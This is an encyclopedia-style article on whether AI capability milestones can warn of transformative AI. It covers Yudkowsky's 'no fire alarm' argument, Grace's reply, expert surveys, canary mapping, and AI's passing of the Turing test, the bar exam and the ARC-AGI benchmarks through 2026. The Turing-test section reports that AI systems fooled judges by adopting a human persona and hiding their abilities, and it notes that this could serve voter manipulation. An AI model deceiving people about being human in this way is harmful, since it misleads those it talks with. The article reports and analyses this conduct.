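# Capability milestones as early warnings of transformative AI

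## What a warning milestone must do, and the 2017 argument that none would be agreed

A capability milestone is a stated achievement in artificial intelligence (AI), such as beating the world champion at Go, that observers can judge reached or not reached. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have proposed watching for particular milestones as early warnings of transformative AI, meaning AI with very large and hard-to-reverse effects on society. Experts' forecasts of when such AI will arrive have long differed by decades. With a good milestone, governments, companies and the public would know when to start preparing. Others doubt that any achievement short of transformative AI itself could serve as an early warning.

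The proposal responds to the risk that government rules made after a technology has spread will come too late, because by then people have arranged their lives around it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call this lock-in. Their mild example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from 1878 and which almost everyone still uses, although many people now think it is a poor design. Lock-in to electricity is more serious, because a country that tried to give it up would probably lose many lives as healthcare and trade broke down.

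### Three levels of transformation

Earlier authors defined transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, or as AI that brings "radical" changes in welfare, wealth or power, but did not specify how much change would count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. They then grade such change by how many parts of life it affects and how extreme it is.

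| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of autonomous drones |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a rise in productivity across the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models through which people operate machines by talking |
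| Radically transformative AI | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks or much of science |

A milestone can be a good warning of one level of transformation and a poor warning of another. A program that reliably picks out faces in a crowd is a good warning of a change in policing, but it is weak evidence that a second industrial revolution is near. An AI system that carries a research project from hypothesis to result would be much better evidence of radical change. It would be useless as a warning about surveillance, though, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI might already be enough to transform surveillance.

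The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Steam power led to the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons transformed warfare without directly leading to a broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change with no smaller change beforehand. A government that waited for productivity to rise before preparing might therefore get no warning. Even if the changes came in order, the warning would be late, because the economic gains from a technology like electricity tend to appear only after many complementary inventions.

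### Four tests of a warning

Milestones are one of several things a forecaster can watch. An indicator is a quantity people track over time because they think it predicts later progress or impact. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score AI systems, and a particular score on it can serve as a milestone. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone used the word "canary", after the birds miners took underground to detect gas, for a milestone that makes many later ones possible or that must be reached before an important one can be.

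A reliable warning has to pass four tests:

- Evidence: the milestone is much likelier to occur if transformation is near than if it is not.
- Lead time: it comes early enough for people to prepare.
- Agreement: people with different views can agree that it has happened.
- Action: people do something because of it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the evidence test. Suppose the chance of transformation within five years is 20%, so that it is near in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds. If AI reaches a milestone in 90% of those 200 worlds and 60% of the other 800, people see the milestone in 180 worlds where transformation is near and in 480 where it is not, which are false alarms. The chance that transformation is near, given the milestone, is then 180 in 660, or about 27%. If AI reaches the milestone in only 10% of the worlds where transformation is not near, the false alarms fall to 80, and the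 chance rises to 180 in 260, or about 69%.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. The starting odds are 1 to 4, and the milestone multiplies them by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.5 in the weaker case (90 divided by 60) and 9 in the stronger (90 divided by 10). The result depends most on how often AI would reach the milestone with transformation still far off, not on how impressive the achievement looks. That frequency is very hard to estimate because we can observe only one history.

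### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, and there is no agreed test for it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet, and who planned to start once some future event showed it was coming.

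Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. Participants filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three people who knew nothing of the set-up sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of participants reported it. Yudkowsky had described all three results in an earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*. If each person in the groups of three had kept an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in more than 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 people in those groups reported it in the first four minutes, according to a passage from the original paper that a reader quoted in the online discussion of *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace's 2021 reply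 to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to look calm, sees that everyone else looks calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. In his view, a fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too. It does this while adding very little evidence of a fire. Most alarms in his experience involved no fire, so he considered an alarm weaker evidence than smoke under a door.

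Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that no AI result would serve as an agreed warning was partly historical. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can be this wrong, Yudkowsky argued, those who know less will be even less able to see it coming. However, he chose these cases because they were surprising and did not count the inventions that experts had dated correctly. The cases also show people misjudging a date, but do not test whether a result named in advance would have corrected them.

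At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the prediction still stood. But people who hesitate this much about the next two years are in a weak position to say which feats will come shortly before AGI.

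Survey answers were also inconsistent. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others in the same survey, asked when every occupation could be automated, said 121 years. Yudkowsky took the difference to mean that the researchers had no real model behind their answers. The order of the questions may explain some of the gap, since the second group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated.

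His strongest point concerns milestones that AI had already passed. Some people had expected that a computer would need progress towards AGI to beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess could be won with methods of little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky saw this as a selection effect, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied on more general methods, and he changed some of his own views because of it. But anyone could still reply that Go, too, had turned out easier than it looked. He wrote that one would need the statistics from a thousand Earths to learn whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, and those statistics would supply the number missing from the arithmetic above.

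Yudkowsky accepted that there would be signs of AGI approaching, but he expected people to be able to dispute them until a working AGI existed. He also expected little of the institutions that would have to respond. If they could ignore a danger thirty years away, he argued, an uncertain sign that it was five years away would not make them competent.

The essay makes one claim about evidence and another about social behaviour. The first is that no result short of AGI will show how much time is left. If that is right, every milestone fails on evidence or on lead time. The second is that no result will make it common knowledge that acting is reasonable, so milestones fail on agreement and action. The smoke experiment supports only the social claim, and the stories about Wright and Fermi support only the evidence claim. Either claim could be true without the other. People leave a building when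 the fire alarm sounds, even though the alarm is poor evidence of a fire, and a result that convinced every specialist might not lead anyone else to act.

Whether a milestone is evidence that AGI is near depends largely on how progress happens. If AGI had a 5% chance of appearing each year, regardless of what had happened before, the expected wait would always be 20 years, even in the year before it appeared, and no milestone could shorten the estimate. If AGI instead requires certain abilities that build on one another, reaching a late one should shorten the estimate. Yudkowsky thought nobody would know which abilities were missing until AGI was nearly complete. The idea of a canary assumes that researchers can identify at least some of them beforehand.

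### Grace's reply and the case for building an alarm

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of fire alarms. She noted that people who had stayed in the smoke during the experiment said afterwards that they had not believed it was a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. They had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected a truth gas. Latané and Darley leaned towards a simpler reading, that people treat the calm of others as information. In another of their studies, people who heard a stranger having a seizure were slower to help when they thought that others could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish does not explain the delay, because those others could not see how they responded. Diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes that someone else will go first, explains it better,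 and it is one of the two main causes given in *Bystander Apathy*. If that is the cause, giving somebody the job of responding may help more than finding a clearer sign.

Yudkowsky could answer that his social claim requires only that people fail to act, whatever the reason. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a review of research since the 1960s, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues noted that a great many studies show people are less likely to help when others are present. But they also reported that the effect did not appear in certain dangerous emergencies, so it is unclear how far a result from a questionnaire room applies to a danger that people take seriously.

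Grace then pointed out that fire alarms do not reliably free people to leave either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, but participants who sat with unresponsive actors stayed where they were. (The researchers never wrote up the rerun, so it is little more than an anecdote.) In another filmed test, people heard an alarm and waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a warden in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks real alarms help by waking people who are asleep, by giving people a reason to leave besides their own nerves, and, in dormitories and schools, by having the backing of an authority who will be angry with anyone who stays. Most of this can happen gradually, without one moment that changes everyone's mind.

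She also doubted that people need an alarm before they act. Several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups were already worried and investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, began with a few scientists and spread despite opposition, leading to the Asilomar conference on its risks. In her view, a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next people to join them.

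One reader replied in the discussion of *Beyond fire alarms* that the absence of natural alarms is the problem, citing COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and continued global warming. Yudkowsky would probably agree. But COVID-19 is an awkward example for both sides, because hardly any government doubted by the spring of 2020 that a pandemic was under way, yet people still disagreed bitterly about how much caution it called for. People can agree on what a sign means without agreeing on what to do about it. Grace conceded that gradual escalation did not seem obviously sufficient, and suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late.

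Grace's most useful point for the study of milestones is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance what the bell means and what everyone should do when it rings. She advised doing the same for AI by finding measurable benchmarks before the social pressure starts, getting authorities to accept in advance what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow, and publishing how far away they are. People don't look frightened when they write a cautious rule years ahead or when they later obey it. Cremer and Whittlestone's method for choosing canaries and the capability thresholds that AI companies later adopted each cover part of what she proposed.

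Yudkowsky had anticipated such proposals. He wrote that if anyone did describe an alarm and say how much time it left, the next person to try would describe something completely different. Grace's version partly escapes this objection, because an alarm with enough authority can move people even if it is not very accurate. But people would stop responding if it stayed inaccurate. Grace recalled fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire. The 480 false alarms in the weaker case above would have a similar effect, so a milestone that failed the evidence test would eventually fail the action test too.

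## 2018–2021: choosing which milestones to watch

To choose a milestone that passes the evidence test, people need some idea of which AI abilities are prerequisites for others. Early researchers in AI forecasting mostly asked experts about timing instead.

### Asking experts for dates

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete responses to a survey conducted at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The researchers avoided terms like AGI and asked about human tasks, meaning everything that people are currently paid to do. AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks, and expected 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The median answers for AI that could do 90% of human tasks were a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 25 and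 a 90% chance within 50.

Experts disagreed widely around these medians. Their answers about the share of tasks covered the entire possible range, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they had minimal value as quantitative forecasts. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two general conferences, and were more certain of them. The survey also asked about near-term events, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%, which nobody should do without inside information. The forecast of 40% by 2023 is also hard to check, because the survey included no list of tasks to count.

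Forecasts of particular milestones are easier to check. The 2016 survey that Yudkowsky criticised also asked when AI would outperform people at specific activities. The researchers expected AI to do so by 2024 in translation, 2026 in writing high-school essays, 2027 in driving a truck, 2031 in retail work, 2049 in writing a bestseller and 2053 in surgery, according to the abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Their forecasts varied widely, but more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about HLMI, according to a comment on AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

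In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded the survey's nearer-term milestone forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts at first scored 0.19. Two days later, an edit to the post changed two debatable verdicts on whether milestones had been met. This raised the score to 0.21, removing a third of the experts' advantage over always saying 50%. Levermore also doubted that accuracy on these questions is much evidence of accuracy on longer-term ones.

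More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated progress on two other benchmarks. The median forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

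Better date forecasts would still give little help in deciding which milestones to watch, because they would not show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

### Gruetzemacher's maps

In 2019 Gruetzemacher argued against forecasts that give only dates, because people mean different things by human-level AI and developers might reach it by several routes. He wanted forecasts to show those routes as well.

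For the trends that would go into such a forecast, he took three requirements from the study of technology forecasting:

- The indicator measures how well the technology performs its function.
- It applies to the new technology and to the older ones that it replaces.
- Enough data exist to calculate its past values.

Chess ratings meet all three. They measure playing strength, apply to both old and new programs, and go back decades. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997, as Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount in *Forecasting AI Progress*. But Kasparov's defeat was weak evidence that AGI was near, so a good indicator can accurately date an event that doesn't matter much.

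Gruetzemacher thought the best indicator for AI as a whole might be the amount of computation used to train landmark systems, which had doubled every 3.5 months between 2012 and 2018. This measure meets the first requirement poorly, since it tracks what developers put into a system rather than what the system can do. Critics had pointed out that training costs were rising much faster than computing was getting cheaper, so the trend could not last long.

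The routes to human-level AI were harder to establish. At a 2009 workshop, 13 researchers working on human-level AI tried to agree on a series of milestones leading to it. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that they agreed on very little and tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research. The workshop produced a grid of seven scenarios, including preschool learning and a test of whether AI could do ordinary jobs, with no agreed path between them. This resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that each expert would describe a different alarm. Gruetzemacher and Paradice partly blamed the method, and proposed drawing the milestones as a network with arrows showing which lead to which.

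Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework combines such a network with data and expert judgment. The forecasters first collect trends, surveys, interviews and maps of possible paths. They ask experts to comment on this material and condense the answers into one map of perhaps six to twenty technologies. For the nearest technologies, they collect probabilities directly, for example from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. A computer then simulates dates for the later ones. A hypothetical household robot might need both reliable grasping and reliable speech. The computer draws a date for each from the collected probabilities, takes the later date and adds a delay for combining the two technologies. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a probability distribution for the robot's arrival. The forecasters use the map for planning and revise it in the next round.

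The advantage over a list of dates is that news about one technology changes the forecast for everything that depends on it. The disadvantages are the cost, the number of experts required and the influence on the result of whoever condenses their answers. Gruetzemacher (2020) demonstrated the framework and two new mapping methods in a doctoral dissertation, also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

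### What forecasters thought they could find out

In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists which questions about AI forecasting deserved research. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Of 32 invited experts, 15 joined, and 12 of these later scored the group's questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

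| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to judge the quality of a benchmark's signal | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The experts rated validating forecasts the most important question and long-term forecasting the least feasible. Judging a benchmark's signal is much the same problem as the evidence test, and they thought it important and slightly more feasible than average. They were more pessimistic about identifying paths, which any map of milestones requires. However, each score in the first four rows comes from only eight or nine people. The experts also left only two minor comments when they had the chance to discuss the first round, so the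 scores mostly reflect separate opinions.

### Cremer and Whittlestone's three steps

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI governance at Oxford and Cambridge, wanted to know which nodes on such a map people should watch. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) presented an early version of their method and won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI progress. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) gives the full account, and a 2024 book includes the same text (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024).

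They assume that abilities build on one another. In human evolution, a musical protolanguage is thought to have made grammar possible. In AI, networks with many layers arguably enabled unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

1. Researchers ask experts from different fields what current AI cannot do. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers to name the milestones on the way to HLMI, because that is outside their expertise. It is better to ask them about the limits of the methods they use every day, and to ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
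2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and the group can give it a stronger meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. Experts can draw separate maps and merge them in a discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. The experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block a very important later milestone. These are the canaries.

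A bottleneck is most informative while AI is still stuck at it. If HLMI requires a certain kind of memory, it cannot arrive while AI lacks that memory, and it may be some way off. Once AI has the memory, one obstacle is gone, but others may remain. The arrows do not show how often AI would get past the bottleneck with HLMI still far away, and the evidence test depends on that number.

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, since they would rather monitor too many milestones than miss an important one. That is sensible if monitoring only takes a few researchers' time, but a low bar will produce too many false alarms if each canary is supposed to trigger a public response.

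### Two illustrations

Cremer and Whittlestone's first illustration is voter manipulation. Researchers would ask people who run online political campaigns or fake accounts what limits their influence. One answer might be that voters stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot, in which case better language processing would make manipulation easier. Experts on language technology, child language and evolution would then map the language skills that a convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of feelings in text, as a possible canary. If it improved, regulators could monitor sentiment analysis research more closely or restrict access to it. The case is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that the effect of such campaigns on elections is disputed.

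The second illustration uses real interviews. Cremer had asked 25 experts, from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, what kept machine learning from reaching HLMI. HLMI here means AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. The answers included common sense, causal reasoning and learning from small amounts of data. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones, drew the arrows themselves and picked three candidate canaries.

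The first candidate is an internal representation that allows variable-binding, which means attaching symbols to what the system has learned so that it can reuse them. In algebra, for example, *x* can stand for any number. The representation should also be disentangled, so that the system can separate the parts of what it observes and recombine them. On the map, grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on such representations.

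Flexible memory, the second candidate, means storing knowledge so that a system can update it and retrieve it in new situations. It depends on compact representations, because raw sensory data would take up too much room. It should let a system reinterpret old information, keep learning from changing data, and plan when rewards come long after actions. They reason that a system cannot learn continuously unless it can find and modify what it stored earlier.

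The third, positing unobservables, is the ability to use concepts not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Cremer and Whittlestone placed it after the ability to handle abstract concepts and before causal reasoning.

### Warnings for the public

Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted the canaries to give people outside the AI industry more say. Developers know much more about coming systems than the people those systems will affect, and the public can't follow every line of research. Canaries would therefore serve as topics for citizens' juries and similar forums, where the people most likely to be affected would discuss a development with experts before it spread. Cremer and Whittlestone pointed to Taiwan, which had consulted citizens openly on technology policy, and suggested that companies and research groups could hold such forums too. They also distinguished real participation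 from consultations that merely legitimise a decision already made.

This meets only part of the action test. Grace proposed committing to particular precautions in advance, but a canary would start a discussion without any such commitment in place.

Cremer and Whittlestone called their HLMI map far from definitive because they had drawn it alone, and the method's value comes from having a varied group argue over the arrows. They warned that a mistaken map could waste money and draw attention away from more important research, and that even a good one could speed up the progress it was meant to warn about by showing developers what to work on next. They thought the benefits outweighed these risks, since without a shared map policymakers would rely on individual scholars' guesses.

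The method's most serious weakness as an early warning is that it assumes a delay between a canary and the progress it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone conceded that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress, and suggested that later maps estimate how long each step would take. Without such estimates, a map shows the order of events but not the time between them.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni was more confident about the delay. In a 2020 article he listed four canaries: AI that formulates its own learning problems, human-level self-driving, AI doctors, and substantive conversation on a rich topic. He chose them by his own judgment, without drawing a map. He argued for waiting, because none was close to being achieved and there would be "ample time" to design off-switches once one was. The online reply *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to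 destroy civilization"* objected that several of these abilities would be signs that human-level AI was close. Someone who waited for an AI doctor would then have little time left, and preparation might take many years. Etzioni gave no reason for expecting a long delay. Chatbots can now hold the kind of conversation he described, so by his account the time to prepare has begun.

### The 2021 map and AI in 2026

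The 2024 reprint repeats the original request for future work to apply the method, and reports no full run in which a varied group of experts draws and debates the map. Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to learn how accurate the method is was to try it and compare its predictions with later progress. Their own HLMI map allows a rough comparison of this kind. The interpretation that follows is this report's, not theirs.

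Mathematical reasoning is the clearest case. The map defines it as the ability to find proofs and follow logical deductions. AI solved about 40% of the FrontierMath problems in 2025, and by 2026 AI systems were producing new proofs that a computer could check. If the map was right, variable-binding must have come first. In one sense it obviously did, because a general proof needs symbols that stand for any number or shape. But this infers variable-binding from the mathematical ability it was supposed to predict.

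Probably no one could have seen the canary collapse beforehand. Cremer and Whittlestone described variable-binding and disentanglement partly in terms of how a system represents things internally, and gave no test for deciding when AI had them. One researcher could have said that language models already bound variables when they wrote simple computer programs. Another could have replied that the models were imitating examples, and could still say so today. The second might even conclude that the arrow was wrong, and that AI can do mathematics without the representations the interviewed experts had in mind. Without an agreed test, the same events fit both views, so the canary failed on agreement and gave no usable lead time, even if the arrow was correct.

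Flexible memory raises a similar difficulty. An AI agent can save notes to a file and consult them later, which looks like storing, retrieving and updating knowledge, even if the underlying model has learned nothing. The definition leaves open whether flexible memory is a property of the model or of the whole system, so it is unclear whether this counts.

Continual learning, which the map places after flexible memory, is easier to turn into a test. The annual *State of AI Report* publishes forecasts and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. This suggests that such learning was not yet considered routine in 2026, so mathematics seems to have advanced well ahead of it. That doesn't contradict the map, which has no arrow from continual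 learning to mathematics, but an impressive result on one branch is therefore weak evidence of progress on another. Unlike the 2021 milestones, the forecast specifies a quantity to measure and a date by which to measure it.

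## 2022–2026: tests that AI passed and what followed

Some older milestones came with a test and a pass mark. People had proposed the Turing test, professional exams, the ARC-AGI puzzles and a list of criteria on a forecasting site as signs of general or transformative AI. AI has since passed the first three and may have passed the fourth.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the person. If judges could not tell them apart, Turing argued, they would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition, reserved a grand prize for a program that could robustly fool expert judges. No program had won the grand prize when the competition ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

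For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. Some systems received only brief instructions, while others were also told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short replies, uses some slang and doesn't pretend to know much.

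| System | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges who could not tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than that, so it seemed more human than the people it competed with. The judges weren't just guessing, since they usually spotted ELIZA. Llama's result was less secure, because it won 65% of its games among the online workers but only 45% among the students.

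Critics have long objected that people are poor judges of intelligence because they read human qualities into simple programs. Critics can also point out that GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona. Jones and Bergen answer that style alone cannot explain the wins, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person. But if judges look for slang and short replies, a machine can win that comparison by using more of them than the person does. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something an AI would know was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a machine had to hide some of its abilities in order to win. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

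The result is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near, but much better evidence that AI can impersonate people. In Cremer and Whittlestone's hypothetical case of voter manipulation, voters stopped chatting when they realised they were talking to a bot. In a five-minute conversation, most people would no longer realise it. It was still unknown after the experiment whether the deception would work in a longer conversation or on an expert judge.

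### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. A separate paper gave the score as 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024).

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed the ranking. The 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Against a recent July group, GPT-4 came out at about the 69th percentile. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) quotes another of Martínez's estimates, which compares GPT-4 with first-time candidates only: the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on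 the essays. The researchers who had produced the original result rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

A milestone like "top 10%" needs a comparison group agreed on beforehand. But even an undisputed 90th percentile would have been weak evidence that AI could replace lawyers. The bar exam works for people because someone who can answer the questions can usually also learn to interview a client, notice a missing document and keep track of a case for months. Nobody had shown that these abilities go together in a language model.

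### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy, and two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did very poorly, and the best GPT score rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024.

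In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and Chollet had not yet been able to test how much that helped.

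Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but denied that it was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test, on which a smart person would score above 95%. He said AGI will be here when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

That next version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Every leading model scored below 1% at its launch, R&D World reported, and in May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

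In September GPT-6 Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with one in which OpenAI's own system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, still a rise of almost 55 points in two months. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on the leaderboard.

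The result also refuted the test makers' prediction that AI would need many more moves than people, even in games it could win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's harness, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether this model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

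Chollet said before AI passed each version that passing it would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts. But his own sign of AGI is hard to use as a milestone, because a failure to invent a suitable task this year could mean either that AI has no weaknesses left or that the designers have run out of ideas. The designers were already working on ARC-AGI-4 by July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

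Models took five years to come close to human scores on the first version, less than 16 months on the second and about six months on the third. These times suggest faster progress on unfamiliar problems, but they are a rough measure because test difficulty and companies' efforts to beat the tests also vary. Passing a single version can mislead. On the leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on the first version, well above o3's celebrated result, but 2.55% on the third.

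### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on FrontierMath also rose fast. AI solved about 40% of its problems in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. A committee that met every two years could have missed the whole rise.

Unlike the bar exam, this test measured an ability that carried over to real work. But OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the tier "having already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". The near-perfect score therefore came too late to serve as a warning that AI would soon contribute to research mathematics.

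### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

A list of several tests might be harder to pass by a trick than one test. In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when a single system would do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that one of Yudkowsky's panellists had named in 2017
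- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learn to explore all of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, with less than 100 hours of play

By February 2026 AI had met several of these criteria, according to a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick that Blockchain News relayed. But people disagreed about which criterion was the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for weaknesses. In the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

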